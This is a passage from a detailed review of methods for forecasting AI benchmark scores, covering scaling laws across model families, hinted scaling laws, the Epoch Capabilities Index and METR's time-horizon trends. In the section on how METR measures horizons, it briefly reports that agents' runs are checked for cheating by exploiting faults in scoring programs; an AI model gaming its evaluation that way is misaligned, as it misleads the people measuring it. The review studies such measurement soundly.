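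The published methods differ in how much they let families vary:

| Method | Shared by all families | Specific to a family | Needed for a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's compute curve (2024) | Slope and level for each benchmark | Nothing | Training compute |
| Observational scaling laws (2024) | Links between capabilities and benchmarks | Slope and level | Several models' scores and compute, or the target model's own scores on other benchmarks |
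| Sloth (2024) | Slopes, and links between skills and benchmarks | One constant per skill | Sizes, training tokens and at least one model's scores |
| Cai and colleagues (2025) | As in Sloth, plus the spread of constants across families | One constant per skill | As in Sloth, or only size and tokens if a wide range is acceptable |

Ruan and colleagues reduced the benchmarks to principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible. They gave each family its own slope and level, and acknowledged that researchers often have only three to five models per family to estimate them from. Their experiments mostly avoided this difficulty by using a large model's scores on some benchmarks to predict its scores on others. This approach, which requires scores from the trained model, can save testing costs but can't help a developer decide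 whether to train it.

Maia Polo and colleagues wanted to forecast scores for models that did not exist yet, so they used the same slopes for every family. They tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, counting base and tuned versions together. For each test family, they kept only the smallest model in the data and predicted the scores of the others. When testing a family's base version, they also removed its tuned version, and vice versa, so that the predictions would not draw on scores from a close relative.

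Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that modelled each benchmark separately, so reducing the benchmarks to a few skills did not make its predictions less accurate. For some benchmarks, a version that used the same constant for all families did almost as well, so it could predict scores for a family with no tested models. For the others, Maia Polo and colleagues say that Sloth usually needs scores from at least one model in the family.

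The skills can also help predict scores on tasks where few models have been tested. The researchers predicted Llama 3 70B's coding scores by estimating its skills, then using other models' results to relate skills to coding scores. The forecasts were fairly accurate. For a test of AI agents, they had to remove the family constants because there was too little data to fit a separate constant for each family without overfitting.

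Cai and colleagues add the assumption that, for each skill, a new family's constant is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the average family. If the family has few scores, the estimate stays close to the average, and it moves away as more scores come in. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The Bayesian version of COCOMO II worked in a similar way, relying on experts where the data were unclear.

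With no scores from a family, the best estimate of its constant is the average across families, but this estimate is very uncertain. The framework measures skills on a scale where family constants have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a benchmark where guessing scores 0% depends on one skill with a weight of 0.5, and an average family would score 50% at a given model size and amount of training text. About 95% of families would then have expected scores between 27% and 73%. The range could be wider for independently trained families, since many of the 170 families in the data are variants of the same few models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

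Scores from smaller models in the same family make the forecasts much more useful. Cai and colleagues calculated 95% prediction intervals for ten models whose smaller siblings were in the data, and nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. Most were narrow, but those for graduate-level science questions and multi-step reasoning about stories were wide, mainly because scores varied around the formula. Estimating the formula's constants more precisely would hardly have narrowed them.

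The shared slopes are less certain than the constants. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, in which they included mathematics, depended mainly on model size and little on training text. Cai and colleagues separated mathematics from other reasoning and found that mathematics depended more on text. Under their formula, the best split of one compute budget is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common-sense reasoning. Both results are at a limit they set on the amount of text.

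One possible reason is that developers often train every size in a family on about the same amount of text. The slope for text is then estimated mostly by comparing families, and newer families tend to be trained on both more and better text. Some of the gains that the fit attributes to more text may therefore come from better text. Cai and colleagues also want future versions to let the slopes differ between families, since a base model and its tuned version may gain different amounts from extra size or text.

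### A test without the new family's data

Cai and colleagues also report a comparison in which, by their description, the fit excludes both the test models and their families. The errors below are in percentage points. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MATH consists of difficult competition problems.

| Method | Family constant | All 12 benchmarks | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
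| Compute | No | 14.2 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Size and tokens | No | 11.0 | 19.2 | 7.9 |
| Compute | Yes | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Size and tokens | Yes | 6.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Sloth, best version | Yes | 5.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, four skills | Yes | 7.1 | 10.5 | 3.4 |

The simplest method with a family constant, which uses compute and no underlying skills, did best overall. Its average error was about a third lower than the four-skill framework's. Sloth's error also depended heavily on the number of skills, ranging from 5.9 to 11.7 points across four otherwise identical versions. Cai and colleagues argue that their method is easier to interpret, which is a better reason to use it than accuracy.

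Cai and colleagues do not explain how a family excluded from the fit gets its family constant. Under their framework, it should get the average constant. Any other method with a family constant would also need a default value for new families. All of these methods would predict the same score for models from two new families if the models had the same size and amount of training text.

The IFEval results make this hard to believe. The ten test models include four pairs, each with a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Without data from either family, a method would have to predict the same score for both models in a pair, so its two errors would add up to at least the gap between their actual scores. An average error of 6.4 points across all ten models is therefore possible only if the gaps averaged 16 points or less. Gaps that small would be surprising, because IFEval tests the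 skill that instruction tuning is meant to teach, and Maia Polo and colleagues found large gains on it.

The methods with family constants therefore probably used some scores from the test families. Smaller models from those families may have stayed in the data, as they did when Cai and colleagues calculated prediction intervals for the same ten models. If so, only the first two rows, with errors of 11 to 14 points, test transfer to a completely new family. The other rows show how much testing a small model from the family can improve a forecast. For the compute formula, doing so reduced the average error by two thirds.

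A family constant helped greatly on IFEval, where tuning makes families differ, but did not help the compute formula on MATH. Small models solve very few MATH problems, so their MATH scores give little information about the family. The four-skill framework can also use their scores on easier benchmarks, which may be why its error on MATH was only 3.4 points. With ten test models, that low error could still be chance. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't measure how well the methods work on current models.

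### When small models score zero

All these methods assume that scores rise along a smooth curve. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that many benchmark tasks do not follow a smooth scaling law, which makes direct forecasts of accuracy unreliable. Hard tests are difficult to forecast partly because small models score close to zero, and many different curves fit those scores equally well.

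Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use hints to get useful information from models that score almost nothing without them. A hint can be the beginning of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third kind combines the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model. Accuracy rises smoothly with more help, even for these weak models.

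The researchers fit one formula to both the model's scale and the amount of help:

accuracy = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)))

C is the logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters, and H is the amount of help, with zero meaning the original test. The constants "low" and "high" are the limits of the curve, and the full formula also sets a minimum score. The researchers fit the curve to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to the scale of the large model they want to forecast. This works because extra help affects accuracy in much the same way as extra scale, so a small model with hints can reach a part of the curve that it could not reach without them.

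The method was tested on Delphi, a series of language models trained with increasing amounts of compute. It predicted the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%, using models trained with at most a thousandth of that model's compute and help from a stronger model. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute reduced the curve's error by only one point.

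Across Delphi and four families of tuned models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For one model that scored 12%, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The size of the improvement partly reflects the choice of cases. The main results leave out families in which every model scored zero on the original test and families in which every model scored above zero. An ordinary curve would probably have done much better on the latter. The Delphi forecasts also depended on repeated training runs. Their average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs at most budgets, but 10.2 points with only one run per budget. Developers who train each size only once may not get the same accuracy.

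Each forecast fits all the constants to a family's smallest models and predicts its larger ones, so it tests extrapolation within a family, not transfer between families. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare models from different families only when ranking them. They ranked seven models with scores near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, giving each model one attempt per problem. Hints raised the rank correlation with the true order by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam.

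An earlier forecast for Delphi did depend on transfer. All the Delphi models available for the fit scored at chance, so William Held estimated the relation between loss and accuracy from models outside Delphi. With hints, even very weak models can provide data for the forecast, so a forecaster can avoid borrowing that relation. Hints could also make it easier to estimate a new family's constant from a small model, but the forecaster would still need access to that model and to worked solutions to the test.

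### Predicting scores from other scores

A forecaster who doesn't know a model's size or compute can use its scores on some benchmarks to predict its scores on others. Zhang and colleagues do this with methods that online shops use to recommend products. They arrange the known scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, and give every model and task a short list of numbers. They fit these numbers so that multiplying a model's list by a task's list item by item, then adding up the results, approximates the known score. The same calculation predicts the missing scores.

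Zhang and colleagues' table covered 72 models and 29 tasks, but only 56% of the possible scores. In the best results, a model's predicted rank on a task was exactly right 45% of the time and within two places 84% of the time. These tests hid individual scores but left the model's other scores, and those of its family, in the data, so they don't measure accuracy on unseen families. A completely new model has no scores in the table, so the method can't learn the numbers that represent it. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that uses only descriptions of models and tasks, which could be applied to a new model.

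The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes this idea further by summarising each model with a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded. In its basic form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

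Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope s, and each model has a capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models with scores on several benchmarks link the scales. If one group of models has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another group has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, we can compare the two groups through the medium benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and measures all other models relative to them.

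The index can't predict scores for a model that nobody has tested, because it doesn't relate capability to compute. Its curves can still transfer to a new family once that family has a few scores, if one number describes the family's abilities well enough. That depends on how much models differ in their strengths.

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type and 0.68 for pairs of different types, so models that did well on one kind of test usually did well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that comparing models from a wide range of dates inflates the correlations, since newer models are better at almost everything. The figures may therefore overstate how easy it is to predict the difference between two current rivals on a particular task.

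Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal components to separate general ability from more specific strengths. The first component explained about half the variation in scores and gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks, so it looks like general ability. The second was borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than random data would produce. Much of the remaining variation could therefore be noise rather than real differences in skill.

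A model's value on the second component rose with its scores on agentic tests, such as computer use, and fell with its scores on vision and difficult mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. If someone estimated the relation between mathematics and agentic scores from one company's models, their predictions for the other company's models would therefore be consistently too high or too low.

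These results depend partly on how Epoch AI handled missing scores. It included only models with at least eight scores and estimated each model's missing scores from the five models most similar to it. If those five often came from the model's own developer, the estimates could have exaggerated the differences between developers.

The general component may exist because models have one underlying ability that improves their results on every task, or because developers work on many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand. Scores would look much the same either way, but the second explanation gives less reason to expect improvement on tasks that developers have neglected. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

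The ECI scale also depends on the formula chosen for it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. So a straight line in ECI over time doesn't show that ability grew at a constant rate, though the index can still be useful for predicting scores.

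Epoch AI also calculates a separate index for some subjects to describe models' particular strengths. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that subject. This corrects each model's level, like the local constant in COCOMO.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general index would suggest. The software advantage has lasted through most generations. The mathematics gap was larger in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index. A forecaster who had corrected for the earlier gap would probably have predicted mathematics scores too low for both.

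## Time-horizon trends across laboratories and model generations

METR's time-horizon trend uses only a model's release date as input, so an outsider can apply it to a laboratory's models without any scores or training details from that laboratory. It therefore predicts the same horizon for all models released on the same day, whoever made them.

### How METR measures a horizon

For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of shorter tasks. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

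METR measures how long a task takes a person by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

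METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It then runs the model in this scaffold six times on each task in a separate test set. Human reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, and change the score where necessary.

Six runs on one task provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks. GPT-5 then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have agreed on only 3% of tasks. The precision of a horizon estimate therefore depends mostly on how many tasks are close to that length, and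 repeating runs adds little.

METR gives priority to testing models whose time horizons will inform an assessment of AI risk, and it sometimes skips important releases. The trend line uses only models that were at the frontier when they came out. METR (2026) counted 17 such models among the 33 it had measured on the original suite.

### Which laboratory the trend describes

The frontier belongs to whichever laboratory is ahead at the time. On METR's original suite, these models set successive records in 2025:

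| Model | Laboratory | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 56 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 94 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 114 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 289 |

The lead changed hands five times between February and November. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the uncertainties are much larger than the gaps. Grok 4's 95% interval, for example, runs from 48 to 235 minutes.

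The trend in record time horizons can steepen even if no laboratory changes pace. Suppose one laboratory's horizon doubles every eight months and another's, which starts lower, doubles every four. The record doubles every eight months until the second laboratory overtakes the first, and every four months afterwards. Someone who saw only the records would wrongly conclude that the laboratories had sped up.

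Fitting a separate trend for each laboratory would avoid this problem, but there are too few models to do it well. On METR's revised suite, Anthropic's horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days. OpenAI's rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in just under four months, a doubling every 137 days. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that the slopes differ. GPT-5's 95% interval is 117 to 480 minutes, so its true horizon could be slightly below the figure for o3, or high enough to imply a doubling every 57 days. That range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the two models' estimates come from the same tasks and share some errors.

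A different measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives better evidence of the company's pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. A forecaster who applied the pooled figure to Anthropic would have estimated 1.4 years of progress at the old pace in one year, rather than the 1.9 estimated from Anthropic's own models.

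METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, since the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

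The trend is least informative about laboratories whose models never reach the frontier. A model that is behind the frontier at release doesn't affect the trend line, so the line can't show how far its developer lags or whether the lag is growing. METR measured several Chinese models with openly available weights during 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 Thinking and some from the Qwen family. Testing conditions for open models may also differ, because METR has to find an outside company to run them, and a company that runs a model badly could lower its measured horizon.

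A forecaster who corrects for such a lag should record it in months, not as a percentage of the leader's horizon. If a laboratory is six months behind and horizons double every seven months, its horizon is 55% of the leader's. If the doubling time shortens to 3.6 months while the lag stays the same, its horizon falls to 31% of the leader's.

### How the doubling time became shorter

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thought the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models (*METR Time Horizons*). That August, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

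METR released a revised suite in January 2026 and another in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The estimates so far are:

| Models in the fit | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
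| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Recent frontier models | November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The November figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In October, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimated 129 days for models since 2023, but it used METR's data, so this is not independent confirmation.

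The starting date affects the estimated doubling time more than the suite does. Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a third on either of the first two suites, while moving from the original suite to the January one shortens it by about a fifth. The rise from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the suite has changed and the models in the fit may have too.

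For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time-horizon trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. This supports exponential growth in general but doesn't establish a constant rate, and the shorter doubling times in later fits suggest that growth has sped up.

Forecasters disagree about whether the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable fraction of compute spending. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no clear slowdown yet.

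### The same models on a new suite

Revising the suite is a kind of recalibration, because the same models get new horizons. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were flawed, and changed the definitions or human times of 53 others. It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and it moved its tests to different software. The results for seven models were:

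| Model | Original suite (minutes) | January 2026 suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.96, so the overall level hardly changed, and multiplying all the old horizons by one number would have corrected almost nothing. The slope did change, because weak models got shorter horizons and strong models got longer ones.

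A straight line through the logarithms of the old and new horizons has a slope of 1.26, so one doubling on the original suite corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. Dividing the original doubling time of 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days, the same as METR's new estimate for models since 2023. A company that re-estimates the exponent of a borrowed cost model makes the same kind of correction. Both corrections require cases of very different sizes. If METR had re-scored only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a slope of 1 would have seemed to fit almost perfectly.

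METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, a natural result of adding tasks without a fixed rule for choosing them. The new doubling time is inside the old confidence interval, but this is limited reassurance because the interval shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

Changing the software mattered less. On the original tasks, the change lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes, though the difference for Sonnet could easily be chance. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, so the choice of software affects some models. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both kinds of software, each model's horizon was almost the same with either.

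A forecast of time horizons on one task suite can't be checked directly against results from another. To separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks, METR needs to run some of the same models on both suites, including old and weak ones, but old models may no longer be available. In January METR re-scored only 14 of the 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some, and it took the horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from the original suite.

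### Forecasts checked against later models

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she raised this a little in case the recent acceleration continued.

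Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that horizons on this sort of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

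By November, according to Faisal, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week means 40 hours, that is above Cotra's January median, at about her 80th percentile, and well below her revised guess. Starting from Opus 4.5, her January median implied that the time horizon would double about every 178 days, and her revised guess implied about every 93 days. Reaching 40 hours by the November update implies a doubling about every 120 days.

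Cotra's starting level was about right, so nearly all of the error in her January forecast came from the slope. Her revision relied heavily on Opus 4.6, whose time horizon had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its true horizon could have been barely longer than Opus 4.5's or about 13 times as long. Cotra knew how weak the estimate was and gave other reasons for her revision, including agents that had written a web browser and a compiler.

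METR's own fits can be checked in the same way. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the January suite and continuing each trend to 20 November 2026 gives:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 36 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 90 hours |

The middle forecast is closest to a 40-hour work week. The long-run trend gives half that, and the fit to the most recent models gives more than twice that. This is only one comparison, and it uses a rounded figure from a new suite. It also assumes the model was released on the day of the update, and an earlier release would mean faster growth.

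Forecasters have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite.

A related forecast missed by much more. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and fitted a trend to models from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later study by the same researchers, tested GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks and put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

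By late 2026, Astra had probably reached the level forecast for the end of the decade. Its performance was near the limit of what the task suite can measure, so its time horizon is uncertain, but even the bottom of the range is above the forecast for 2028. Its scores were much higher on tasks that require several consecutive steps of reasoning, such as following a chain of references or solving puzzles. A trend fitted to seven years of models did not accurately predict the next generation's performance, even on the same tasks.

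### One steepness for every model

METR's original method estimates two numbers for each model, its horizon and its steepness. Alexander Barry, in work for METR, tried using one steepness for all models, so that only the horizon varied. Nguyen and Fithian compared the two methods on 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. They split the tasks' 79 families of closely related tasks into five parts, fitted the curves on four parts and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

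The predictions were judged on 12 measures, made up of four scores that were each calculated with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two scores assess the predicted chances of success, and two assess the horizons at 50% and 80% success. The weightings differ in how much large families of similar tasks count. The shared steepness did better on 11 of the 12 measures. The exception was the score for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally.

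This is encouraging for transfer, because a forecaster can borrow the steepness and estimate only a new model's level. With a steepness of 0.6, as in the first section's example, a model that solves 40% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of about 2.5 hours. A shared steepness also makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth in this example, so the 50% and 80% trends must have the same doubling time. METR finds that the two doubling times are very similar.

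The result doesn't prove that all models have the same steepness. Separate estimates are noisy when there are few tasks, so a shared value can predict better even if the models differ, provided the differences are smaller than the noise. Partial pooling might do better than either method. The test also held out tasks rather than laboratories, so it doesn't show how well the shared steepness would fit a new developer's models.

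Nguyen and Fithian also tried replacing METR's straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve that could rise or stay flat but not fall. They used the same curve for all the models, and it improved on the shared straight line on all 12 measures. In METR's earlier work, a separate curve for each model had not improved the predictions.

The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In the flat region, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

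This affects the trend because GPT-4-era models have horizons in that range, and a fit that starts in 2023 depends heavily on them. If a model's success rate barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small change in results can greatly shift the task length at which it crosses 50%. This may partly explain why GPT-4's horizon fell so much on the January suite. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's curves gave horizons substantially different from METR's, some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

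Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, so METR's method may track overall ability well even where the figure in minutes is unreliable.

### Errors in the human times

How errors in human task times affect the trend depends on whether the errors are the same for short and long tasks. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

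The horizons themselves were much less stable. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look quicker than it is if slower people tend to give up. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

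ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the listed times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and progress would be faster than the published trend. For example, tasks listed at one hour might be timed correctly while those listed at 16 hours would take an ordinary professional 32. A rise from one listed hour to 16 would then be five doublings instead of four, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be 3.2 months.

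Experts' guesses of how long tasks take humans could make the estimated doubling time too short or too long. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. If the experts' guesses were twice the true times at the long end, there would have been three doublings instead of four, and the doubling time would be 5.3 months. To check these guesses, METR would need more people to complete long tasks, and each attempt can take days.

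### Few long tasks and similar training tasks

The most capable models solve most of the suite, so a few long tasks determine their horizons. If 20 tasks near a model's horizon largely determine it and the steepness is 0.6, solving 12 of them instead of 10 raises the estimated horizon by about 60%. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably.

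Adding long tasks to the suite makes horizon estimates more precise. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the original suite and 2.3 times on the January suite. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the January suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has much longer tasks, so it can measure stronger models. It may also give earlier models different horizons, as the January suite did.

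Another objection is that laboratories can train on tasks similar to METR's. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 warns that a developer could raise its horizon this way, perhaps without meaning to. METR keeps some tasks private and requires companies that run open models not to retain its data, which makes it harder to train on the exact tasks but doesn't prevent training on similar ones.

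Such practice can be a legitimate way to make a model more useful for programming. It becomes a problem for forecasting if one laboratory does more of it than another, because a model can have a longer horizon without being better at other work. The pooled trend may also partly reflect a growing emphasis on this kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, fields that laboratories had deliberately targeted and where programs can check the answers. METR's tests on work that is harder to check, and its horizon estimates outside software, suggest that horizon length varies greatly by task.

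A more basic difficulty with very long tasks is that human time might stop predicting which ones agents could finish, if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a team could divide them among its members. Cotra points out that most months-long projects can also be divided, whereas a one-hour debugging task usually can't.

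She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. Team times could be a better measure of difficulty for very long projects, but METR would have to establish how they relate to individual times before anyone could use them to extend the present trend.

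## Time-horizon trends across task domains

METR's main suite consists mostly of software work, so using its trend to forecast progress in driving, office work or law means assuming that the trend transfers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, is the broadest test of that assumption. It estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, almost entirely from public scores.

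### Estimating horizons from published scores

METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. Few had proper measurements of human time, so METR used whatever it could find:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
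| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | A rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard problems |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | One researcher's attempts at 28 problems, 24 of them correct |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | A three-hour exam, divided among 15 questions |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer from screen images | Length of demonstrations, raised by 38% because people solved only 72% of the tasks |
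| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Driving | Distance, at an assumed 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways |

When a benchmark had scores for individual tasks, or for groups of tasks such as easy and hard, METR fitted both the horizon and the steepness. On multiple-choice tests it also allowed for guessing.

Some benchmarks had only an overall percentage for each model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness. For these, METR assumed a steepness of 0.6, the average on its software suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce the observed score. METR therefore assumed that the steepness transfers from software to these benchmarks when testing whether the software trend does.

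The assumed steepness affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes, and newer models raise the score from 30% to 80%. The log-odds of success rise by 2.23, and dividing this by the steepness gives the number of times the horizon has doubled. A steepness of 0.6 gives 3.7 doublings, while 1.2 gives 1.9. If the true steepness is 1.2, a forecaster who assumes 0.6 will think the horizon is doubling twice as fast as it is.

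The assumed steepness also affects individual horizons, especially those far from the benchmark's typical task length. In this example, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of ten minutes at any steepness, but a model that scores 30% has a horizon of 3.8 minutes if the steepness is 0.6 and 6.1 minutes if it is 1.2.

METR checked the method on benchmarks with more detailed data by using only their overall scores. On its own suite, the resulting horizons were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. This was an easy test because the method assumes a steepness of 0.6, which is the average for that suite.

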